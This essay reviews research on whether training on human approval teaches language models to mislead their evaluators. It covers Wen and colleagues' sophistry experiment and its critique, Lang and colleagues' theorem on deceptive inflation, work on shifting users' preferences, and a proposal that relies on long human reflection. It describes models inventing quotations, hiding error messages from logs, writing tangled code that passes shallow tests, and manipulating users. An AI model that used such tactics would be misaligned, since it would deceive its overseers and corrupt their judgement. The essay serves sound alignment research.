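# Evidence that trained models mislead or sway their evaluators, and what it shows about corrupted human reflection

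## Training on human approval, and leaving hard questions to people who reflect

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the first model until its answers get high scores from the second. The method became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and developers still use it. Its weakness is that people can misjudge answers, and several studies report that models trained this way get better at winning approval for answers that do not deserve it.

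The weakness matters beyond chatbots, because one proposal for making very capable AI safe relies on human judgement even more than RLHF does. Nobody knows how to write down what such a system should value, so the proposal has the AI keep people safe while they work out what they want, over years or generations, and act on their conclusions. The proposal fails if AI systems can distort that long reflection without anyone noticing.

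### How RLHF works

Some goals are very hard to specify, though people can easily recognise when they are met. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. No formula settles which is better, but a reader can pick one, and picking is far easier than writing a good poem. RLHF turns such choices into a training signal.

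The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI. They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet. A model like that tends to continue a question instead of answering it. OpenAI hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test, and the work then went in three steps:

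1. The contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several responses that the models had produced. The researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how well people would like it.
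3. On 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

No person takes part in the third step. The reward model replaces the contractors, and whatever it has learned about their tastes and blind spots now shapes the training.

Reward models usually give each answer A a score r(A), on the assumption that a person prefers A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, A has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to 88 per cent. Developers fit the scores by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Lambert points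 out that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

In the third step, developers limit how strongly they optimise for the score by subtracting a penalty from it. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output has drifted from that of the starting model. Lambert shows that a perfectly optimised model would produce each answer with a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

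Optimisation can turn a moderate preference among human judges into a near-certainty in the model. In a made-up example, a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers to a question, one correct and the other wrong but better presented. The wrong answer scores one point higher, so people would pick it 73 per cent of the time. When choosing between the two, the optimised model gives the wrong answer 88 per cent of the time if β is 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time if β is 0.1. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but they move the model in the same direction.

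RLHF is still a useful method. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time when the two models were the same size, and they still preferred an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. InstructGPT was also more accurate. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should contain only what the source contains, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. The method works because approval and correctness often rise together. However, Ouyang and colleagues claim only that it fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they do not equate those preferences with human values in general.

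An *evaluator* is anyone whose judgement trains or tests a model, or who relies on its advice. Since 2022, developers have expanded their sources of feedback beyond paid contractors. They still collect *annotator feedback* from people paid to compare answers, but they also collect *user feedback* from people using the product, who give a response a thumbs up or down or choose between two responses. AI models supply some of the comparisons too, though leading developers do not publish what share.

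RLHF is also now just one stage of training. Developers reward correct answers directly when a computer can check them, as with mathematics problems or programs that come with tests. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as taking a growing share of the computing power that goes into frontier models. Evaluators' mistakes should do less damage where answers can be checked this way than they did in 2022. Developers still depend on somebody's opinion for tone, advice and anything else without a checkable answer, including questions about what people should value.

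### Correct, approved and scored

An answer's correctness, its approval by a human evaluator, and its score in training are easy to confuse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured all three on programming problems and found that they clearly diverged.

They took the problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test. To measure approval, they recruited students with Python experience and gave them ten minutes per program. The students could read the code, run it and write their own tests, and a program counted as approved if they rated their confidence in it above 50 per cent.

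Because the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programs, they used a training score that stood in for the students' judgment. Evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the collection.

This crude rule imitated human judgement well. It correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one student and another. Actual correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49. A model optimised on that reward was therefore trained towards something closer to what evaluators approve than to what is true, and most developers would have called the reward a good one.

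In one case from the experiment, a student wrote four tests for a program that the model had produced after reinforcement learning. The program passed all four, and the student recorded 100 per cent confidence that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of official tests. Before reinforcement learning, the same model had written a program for the same problem that passed none of the official tests and failed the first test its evaluator wrote. A person relying on these verdicts would have rejected the earlier program and used the later one, which was better but still broken. Wen and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

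The three quantities can diverge in two ways. The reward model can be wrong about what people would approve of. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare fragments of text, which no human reader would have approved of, because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores. People can also be wrong about the answer, as the student was. Both cases count as *reward hacking*, which means raising the training score without doing better at whatever the score was supposed to measure. Neither requires the model to intend anything, because training makes high-scoring output more common whatever the reason for the score.

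Developers have a fair chance of catching the first kind. Reward models are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Lambert thinks some divergence of this kind is unavoidable whenever a learned model supplies the reward.

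This check can't detect a blind spot that the evaluators share. Both reward models learned from the same pool of people, so any shared blind spot would be in both halves of the data, and the two models would agree on the wrong answer. Reading samples of the output by hand helps only if the reader can see what the evaluators missed, and Wen and colleagues note that developers, being human, can be misled in the same way. They could detect the gap between approval and correctness in their own experiment because somebody had already written the 34 tests.

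### Leaving the hard questions for later

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) also starts from the difference between looking right and being right. It was published by the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates machinery that protects a diamond. For each possible sequence of actions, the AI predicts what the security camera will show, and it carries out the sequence whose predicted video people rate most highly. Some sequences stop a thief, but others let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good.

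To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some form represent the tampering. The problem is getting the AI to report it when asked, for instance, whether the diamond is still in the room. An obvious method is to train the AI on questions whose answers people already know. But a system that reports what a person would conclude from watching the video would do at least as well in that training as one that reports what happened. The two agree on easy cases, and wherever the trainers have made a mistake, the system that reports the person's conclusion fits the training data better. This is again the gap between correct answers and approved ones. Christiano and his co-authors had no solution in 2021, and Christiano put the chance that one exists even for the worst case at about 50 per cent.

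*Narrow elicitation* is a deliberately modest target. It requires an AI to answer honestly only those questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. Examples include whether the person on the camera is really there, and whether she is the same person who was there yesterday or a double. It excludes questions that depend on definitions, ideas that humans do not yet have, and events that humans have no way to ask about.

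Two examples from Christiano and colleagues show when an AI's explanation is acceptable and when it is false. In both, tiny machines in Bob's brain affect his behaviour. In the first, someone asks Bob for a random number and he says seven. The AI may put this down to chance, since people have no better account of why anyone says seven. In the second, someone asks Bob for the capital of France and he says Paris. People can explain this answer by saying that he learned it and is being honest. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such things, and it produced the word, then an AI that credits his schooling has given a false answer to a clear question.

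Honest answers of this limited sort are not enough for deciding how to run the world. People would also want to ask the AI how good an action's consequences would be, which is far outside narrow elicitation. The answer might depend on whether some alien form of life matters morally, and people today may lack the concepts to decide that. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem with *indirect normativity*, which defines the AI's goal by what people would conclude after a good process of reflection instead of stating the goal directly.

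Their version relies on a chain of trust. It starts with a person today and an AI considering many possible actions. Each action leads to a different tomorrow, and most of those tomorrows contain a version of the person who is one day older. She can judge one day ahead but not the far future, so she asks the AI about these possible selves, including whether they have eaten, whether they are hurt, and whether they are really who they appear to be. In one example, the AI either locks a door or leaves it unlocked. The self behind the unlocked door has missed a meal, so the person prefers the self behind the locked one. From all the possible selves, she chooses the one whose decisions she would most trust, called H1.

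H1 does the same, choosing H2 from the same range of possible worlds, and H2 then chooses H3. If all goes well, each is a little wiser than the last, and after very many steps the chain reaches someone, H_limit, who understands the considerations that the first person could not. The AI then picks its action today according to how much H_limit would like it. By default, each person chooses a near-future self, but anyone in the chain may instead hand over to another person who seems wiser, or to a machine.

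Only the first person actually answers the AI. It has to act before the others exist, so from H1 onwards it predicts what each would ask and choose. Christiano and colleagues do not expect an AI to foresee in any detail what people will think generations from now. They argue that it needs to foresee very little. Whatever those people come to value, they will be unhappy to find themselves powerless. An AI that understands this can keep people safe, gather resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for instructions. Christiano and colleagues hope that a well-behaved AI could manage this, because an equally able AI with bad aims would have to plan for its own future copies in much the same way.

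They offer all this as a sketch, and they say that it may not even be desirable as it stands. Its job is to make plausible that narrow honesty could be enough. Some of the gaps are technical. The future is uncertain, so people would really be choosing among probability distributions over future selves. The AI would also have to answer questions such as what a person would say next week if it took one action now and another later, and the authors are unsure whether that is a reasonable thing to ask of it. Beyond these, they list four assumptions that the proposal cannot do without:

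- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People can accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and meanwhile look after the basics as present-day morality understands them. Looking after the basics must also be compatible with gathering resources and keeping people safe.
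- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say, at least as complex as the reasoning in the report itself.
- The people taking part are basically reasonable, and they reason correctly about their situation, to the same standard.

The list rests on a more general hope, that people are right to trust their future selves. The defense of this hope is a comparison with ordinary life. People already make choices that shape who they become, and small errors might send that process off course with or without AI. It is also hard to see who could find good answers if future people cannot, given generations to work and any tools they choose to build.

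This defence is fair as far as it goes, but it compares the chain with reflection as people have always done it. The people in the chain would be reflecting alongside very capable AI systems, on the basis of what an AI tells them. Each of them is an evaluator who looks at what a system reports and gives a verdict, much as the student did with the broken program, and that verdict decides who judges next. All three quantities from the programming experiment have some counterpart here. H_limit's verdict corresponds to approval, and the AI's prediction of that verdict corresponds to the training score. Correctness is harder to match. The experimenters could check the student's opinion against 34 tests, but in the chain the final verdict *defines* what the AI should aim for, and nobody has an answer key to check it against.

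Christiano and colleagues recognise that someone might subtly manipulate the people in the chain. Narrow elicitation would not reveal this, so they look for a separate defence. Training on approval may make models better at swaying the people who judge them. If it does, how much defence the chain needs depends partly on whether that influence is limited to short evaluations, such as a ten-minute verdict on a program, or also reaches people who reflect for years with AI help and then hand their judgement on to someone else.

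## Three readings of the evidence

The same experiments can support three conclusions about people who reflect for years with AI help. On the *early-warning* reading, a model winning a student's approval for a broken program is a small case of the corruption that would ruin the chain of trust, and the problem will grow as models become more capable. On the *repairable-fault* reading, such results come from particular reward signals, datasets and tests, which developers can correct. On the *separate-problem* reading, the results are weak evidence in either direction, because misleading people about a fact is different from corrupting their values.

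Some of the people quoted below have argued for more than one of these readings, and none of them denies that the incentive to mislead exists.

### The early-warning reading

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described the general worry more than three years before ChatGPT, so it is a forecast rather than an interpretation of the experiments. It begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade a voter to back a certain candidate can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. This method can't be used to help the voter decide whether that candidate would bring about the society he hopes for, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between making people feel less uncertain and increasing their knowledge.

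Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. Christiano expects people to correct the early failures with better measures and ad hoc restrictions, and expects this to work for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for unaided people to correct. They then use more trial and error to correct it, which again requires something easy to measure. In one of the post's examples, wealthy investors who try to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People may never agree that things have gone wrong.

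The forecast rests on an argument about incentives. A rating depends on the work and on what the evaluator sees, believes and wants. Training on ratings therefore reinforces behaviour that changes the evaluator just as readily as behaviour that improves the work. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this argument about models trained on users' reactions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and they expect stronger training methods to produce more effective manipulation.

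Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of part of the argument in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They consider an evaluator who sees only some of what an AI agent does. In their main example, the agent installs software by typing commands, and the evaluator reads a log of the output. The agent can discard any error messages by adding a few characters to a command, so the log won't show that an installation failed.

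Each course of events has a true value to the evaluator, and it also has an apparent value, which is what the evaluator would expect it to be worth after reading the log. Averaged over everything an agent does, these give the agent's true value J and its apparent value J_obs. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF trains the agent to maximise J_obs. The evaluator's *overestimation error* is the average amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, counting the cases where it falls short as zero. The *underestimation error* is the same thing in the other direction. Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to some reference agent:

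- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference agent.
- *Overjustification*: the agent has a lower underestimation error and a lower J than the reference agent.

Suppose two agents attempt installations, and evaluators approve any log that shows no error. The first agent honestly leaves its errors in the log. It succeeds 60 per cent of the time and gets 60 per cent approval. The second hides its errors and so loses information it could have used to fix problems. It succeeds only 50 per cent of the time, but every log looks clean, so it gets 100 per cent approval. Training on approval favours the second agent by 40 percentage points, although its success rate is 10 points lower. The *false positive rate*, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right, is zero for the first agent and 100 per cent for the second.

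Overjustification is less intuitive because it gives people accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. In the software case, suppose a package always installs correctly but prints nothing when it does. Evaluators are unsure what the silence means, so they value the result at 0.5. An agent can remove all doubt by printing a long report, but reading it is a nuisance that lowers the true value by 0.2. Evaluators rate the agent that prints the report higher, even though it leaves them worse off, since the package installs correctly either way.

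| Agent | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its errors | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides its errors | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Succeeds silently | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Succeeds with a long report | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same log. If the agent that looks best is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the agent that is. For any agent, J_obs minus J equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The agent that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both. A higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation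 error together with the lower J is overjustification.

Deceptive inflation, like other reward hacking, requires no intent. The theorem describes only the end point of ideal training with unlimited data, and does not estimate how large the errors will be or how close real training comes to them. Most importantly for the question of reflection, the evaluator in the theorem wants the same things throughout. Only the evaluator's beliefs go wrong, and somebody could correct them by inspecting the computer.

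*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) deals with evaluators whose preferences can change. In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or do nothing. The user dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also makes him like them, and each later exposure scores 100. If developers train the system to maximise the total of these scores, each based on his preferences at the time, then showing him conspiracy theories yields a higher total than doing nothing from the third exposure onwards, because his original objection counts only once.

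They prove a general version for simple settings in which a person's wants can change once and never back. If the long-run average score after the change would be higher than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, whether or not it is good for the person.

The condition about planning ahead matters a lot for reflection that lasts years. A system trained only on the rating of its next answer can't learn, from that training, to influence people in ways that take a hundred conversations to raise its ratings. But short horizons also cause problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's ratings today but reduces their trust in the system later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. They conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to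 influence people.

The claim that the problem grows with ability also needs a qualification. In the software example, hiding errors raises approval because the honest agent fails 40 per cent of the time. An honest agent that always succeeded would earn 100 per cent approval and gain nothing by hiding. So on tasks where evaluators can recognise success, a more capable model has less reason to mislead them. The incentive remains for tasks that are still too hard for the model and for tasks where evaluators can't recognise success, which probably include working out what to value.

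### The repairable-fault reading

The agent that hid its errors scored higher because evaluators followed a bad rule. Suppose that successful installations print a confirmation, and that hiding errors leaves the confirmation in place. Evaluators could then give full marks to a confirmed installation and a lower mark, c, to a log with neither a confirmation nor an error. The honest agent would still score 0.6, while the one that hides errors would score 0.5 + 0.5c. Hiding errors would raise the score only if c were above 0.2, so a moderately suspicious evaluator would remove the incentive.

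Lang and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in their simulations. The trained agent stopped hiding errors when they raised the evaluator's suspicion of a missing message to exactly the level they had predicted from their calculations. They also note that a perfectly rational evaluator who knew precisely how the agent behaves would make no error on average, even without seeing the log.

They then tried to repair the training method itself by having it take into account what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. In four small test cases, the standard method never found the best agent and the repaired method found it in three, though they attributed one of the three to luck. To use the repair, developers would need to know what evaluators believe, which is hard to determine when the evaluators are real people in complicated settings. Even then, several different sets of preferences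 would sometimes produce exactly the same judgements, so no amount of data would reveal which set is the evaluator's.

The repairable-fault reading also has empirical support. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examine the experiment by Wen and colleagues and argue that bugs in the set-up may explain much of the result. They doubt that the experiment reveals much about ordinary training on annotator feedback. But they say it is "clearly true" in theory that the incentive to mislead exists, and that it has already caused trouble in real products through user feedback. They dispute how far standard training leads models to act on that incentive.

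Carroll is also a co-lead author on the study by Williams and colleagues, in which models trained on simulated users learned to manipulate them, and the lead author on the paper with the conspiracy example. Someone can believe without contradiction that the incentive is real, that user feedback brings it out strongly, and that the best-known experiment on annotator feedback is unsound.

Some comments on Christiano's post express a broader optimism. Rohin Shah somewhat expected people to solve the problem of easy measures by default, because they could use capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman thought that people with fairly well-behaved AI would immediately use it to build better-behaved AI, and would largely undo problems such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would avoid the catastrophe he described.

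All these repairs require someone who can recognise the fault. That is easy enough with an installation, because anyone can check whether the software runs. Another commenter pointed out that using AI to correct AI works if people can check the corrections, but then the original problem was not so hard. Williams and colleagues believe that every form of feedback is somewhat imperfect and can be gamed. If so, developers can keep shrinking the problem but never remove it, and success depends on whether they can keep up as the questions get harder.

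### The separate-problem reading

When an evaluator approves a broken installation, someone can show them what they missed. But *reflective deliberation*, the long process in which people work out what they value, is supposed to change people. If an AI's argument leads someone to care about things they used to ignore, the process may have worked as it should, and there is no equivalent of a failed test to show that it didn't.

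Most people would intuitively discount the user's later opinion in the conspiracy example because the system produced it, but the scores alone don't justify doing so. The same scores would fit a person who hates the idea of learning the piano, is pushed into lessons, and is then glad of every one. As Carroll and colleagues point out, changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. An AI that knew only how the person would rate each outcome, before and after the influence, could not tell the two cases apart.

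They compare eight rules for deciding which version of a changing person an AI should serve, and find flaws in all of them. An AI that serves people as they are at each moment may gain by changing them. One that serves them as they are at the end can ignore everything they objected to along the way. One that serves them as they were at the start may trap them in views they would have outgrown, like a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy thinking a patient endorsed on the first day. The strictest rule allows an AI to act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. In the conspiracy example, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

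Indirect normativity is close to another of the eight rules, which picks out one version of the person as the correct judge. The objection is that choosing the version is itself a moral choice. The chain of trust spreads that choice over many small steps, but the people making it may already have changed under the AI's influence.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a paper for a 2023 workshop on moral philosophy and AI, argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. It holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because an AI that protected people from every influence on their values would also put an end to their reflection.

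A workable definition of *corrupted deliberation* therefore has to look at how a conclusion came about. Deliberation is corrupted if a person reaches a conclusion because of an influence they would have rejected beforehand had they understood it. Someone may accept in advance that a good argument could change their mind about almost anything, and still refuse to have it changed by flattery or exhaustion. This definition allows people's values to change, but it relies on their earlier judgement about which methods of influence are acceptable, and that judgement could also be mistaken.

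Whether this is a separate problem is disputed. In the same discussion in 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and philosophy, listed dangers that Christiano's post had left out. One was AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone "effectively insane". Another was that people might lock in their values too early, partly to protect them from manipulation. Christiano, the main source of the early-warning reading, classed both as different problems from intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what people want, though well-aligned AI might help with them. Wei Dai disagreed about the propaganda and called it an extreme case of the post's own subject, getting what one can measure.

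Wei Dai has kept returning to the subject. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a later list of neglected problems, includes risks from the interaction between human nature and AI design. Forethought's interview *could ai help solve philosophy* discusses whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy" (roughly, what makes philosophical reasoning good) before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. If they do, removing every bug from RLHF would still leave the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

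The separate-problem reading is most convincing for cases where people have the facts right and an argument still leads them astray. It is less convincing where influence works through false beliefs, as a lot of ordinary manipulation does. If an AI falsely tells someone that everyone who studied a moral question reached the same answer, and they change their values as a result, the false claim has both misled them about a fact and corrupted their deliberation. Experiments on misleading evaluators are relevant to such cases, even if they can't cover cases where people have the facts right.

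### Where the readings part

The three readings lead to different expectations on six points, and evidence can bear on each of them.

- *Are the effects real under sound training?* If they disappear once models and evaluators have the information they need, the repairable-fault reading gains most. If they survive, it loses its best explanation of the experiments on annotator feedback.
- *Where do the effects come from?* A model might flatter people because it learned to from internet text, because of a quirk in the reward model, or because evaluators like flattery. Only the last of these directly supports the argument about incentives.
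- *Do they reach what people want?* Accepting a broken program is a mistake about a fact. A *preference shift*, meaning a change in what a person wants or likes that is caused by what a system shows them, would be much closer to corrupted deliberation, and would weaken the case for treating it as a separate problem.
- *Do they last?* Influence that fades within days could distort decades of reflection only if something kept renewing it. People who consult AI every day might give it the opportunity.
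- *Does reflection protect people?* Time, discussion and rival sources of advice may expose bad arguments. They may also give a persuasive system more chances, particularly if the rival sources are AI systems with similar training.
- *Would honest answers expose the influence?* Narrow elicitation should reveal a hidden error message or an invented expert consensus. It may not help if every statement is true and the influence lies in which truths the AI mentions, or in how it argues from them.

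## Whether training on raters' verdicts teaches models to defend wrong answers

The early-warning interpretation depends heavily on the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Half of the experiment involved the broken programs described earlier. The other half tested reading comprehension, and it showed the larger rise in false positives and drew the more serious criticism.

Other researchers had already produced misleading models on purpose, by telling a model to deceive, training it on bad behaviour, or using rewards built to be exploited. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce misleading models by accident. They called the effect *unintended sophistry*, meaning that a model becomes more convincing when it is wrong, although nobody trained it to mislead.

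### Two tasks and three reward signals

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it.

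They used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, each with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning both on good examples, they applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For the questions, a *task-specific* reward model had learned from people's earlier verdicts on argued answers.
- Also for the questions, a *general* reward model had learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots.
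- For the programs, the two-test rule described earlier stood in for raters' verdicts.

People judged the finished models in every case. For the questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage on screen. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program. The researchers started with 45 freelancers and 20 students and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, cheated or simply agreed with whatever the model argued. They paid more for correct verdicts, did not reveal which answers came from the trained model, and never showed anyone the same question twice. These evaluators were probably more careful than the average rater.

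Training raised approval in all three cases, but correctness improved little or not at all. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as a case study, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the general reward model.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
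| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both versions are judged on the same questions.

If the share of correct answers stayed constant, these numbers also show which answers gained approval. Each additional approval raises the approval rate, but it raises the error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is correct. For the programs, the approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, the approval rate rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6. Extra approvals of wrong answers therefore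 added 10.8 points to the approval rate, and lost approvals of correct answers took away 4.8. The evaluators became worse at judging both wrong and correct answers, and ended up right less than half the time.

Error rates rose for 71 per cent of the evaluators under the task-specific reward model, 76 per cent under the general one, and nine of the ten students, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain the result. The evaluators did not reduce their effort either. The freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. With only ten students, however, the programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

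Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding only the right option or a program that passed every test. People then judged 160 randomly chosen items. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the reward ignored the quality of the arguments, so the arguments became unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which depended on what the reward measured.

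### How the models won approval

The reading models invented evidence both before and after training, but what they invented before training was often irrelevant or made no sense. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model picked the wrong answer, that publishers would gain money, and supported it with apparent quotations full of figures about the British, American and Australian economies. The evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as a reason.

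The trained model also chose real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it argued more consistently. Before training, it might begin by defending option A and finish by defending option B. Consistency is good in an argument for a correct answer, but here it removed one of the signs that evaluators had relied on to spot a wrong one.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow the code had to rely on writing simple tests, the kind of check that training had rewarded the model for passing. The programs also avoided the obvious errors that students tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

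In one case, the earlier program passed 58.1 per cent of the official tests, and the student found its missing condition just by reading it. The later program passed only 32.6 per cent. The student struggled to understand it, wrote three tests, saw it pass all three and wrongly approved it. Here the student approved the worse of the two programs, whereas the program approved in the example described earlier was the better one.

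A method that detects deliberately planted deception from a model's internal activity did little better than chance on these models.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published their critique on the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They had originally wanted to build on the experiment. When they ran the published code on the reading questions with the general reward model, they at first got the same result, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released as their starting point already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

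The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model, though the passages averaged about 5,000. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that they did not in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model was given none of the story and scored each argument with only the question and the two options for context.

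The reward thus depended on convincing a judge that could not check the answer, and the model usually had no way to work out the answer itself. Training had little chance of raising the reward by making the model right more often, but it could still do so by making the model's answers sound right.

The critics then repaired the set-up by replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, having the model reason before answering, and giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50. The reward rose along with accuracy, and the reward hacking disappeared. Their prompts also describe a check that marks for the judge which quotations appear in the story, so invented quotations would no longer have helped the model.

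This is strong evidence against the original reading result, but the critics reran only one of the three settings and had no people judge the repaired model. They showed that the model was right more often, but did not measure how convincing it was when wrong. A model could become both more accurate overall and more convincing when it is wrong.

Nobody knows whether the repaired model's false positive rate would have risen, but suppose it had risen as in the original experiment, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. At the start, 51 per cent of the model's answers were wrong, and evaluators would have wrongly accepted about 24 per cent of all answers. At the end, 28 per cent were wrong, and evaluators would have wrongly accepted about 20 per cent of all answers. People relying on the model would have been misled less often overall, even though its remaining mistakes would have been harder to catch.

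The critics' own control run also complicates their explanation. They reinstated the cuts and hid the story from the reward model again, but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking. The original result therefore needed something besides the missing text, perhaps the older model or the way it was prompted. This fits their general complaint that the result is fragile, but not their summary's statement that the reward hacking was *entirely* due to the missing information.

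They defined reward hacking as the reward rising while accuracy fell, but Wen and colleagues had predicted only that the reward and human approval would rise without a matching gain in correctness. A model whose reward climbs while its accuracy stays at chance would still fit that prediction, and finding out whether it misled people would have required another human study.

The programming half had milder faults. The experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code and so offers another explanation for one of the tactics. But the critics did not retrain the programming model, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect.

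### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may well do it. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They stood by the claim of unintended sophistry but allowed that intention is a matter of degree. They described their system as a *model organism*, a model that researchers create to study a particular fault.

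The point about hurried raters has some force, because reading a whole passage would take around a quarter of an hour and the evaluators had three minutes. But even in three minutes a person can look for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The defence of the cut stories is weaker, because a developer who noticed that a model couldn't answer most of its training questions would fix the problem.

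The critics also objected that the original paper never mentioned these choices. A table in its appendix does list the training inputs as the question and answer options, with no story. But it lists the same inputs for the model that received a shortened story, so a reader could hardly have worked out the design from it.

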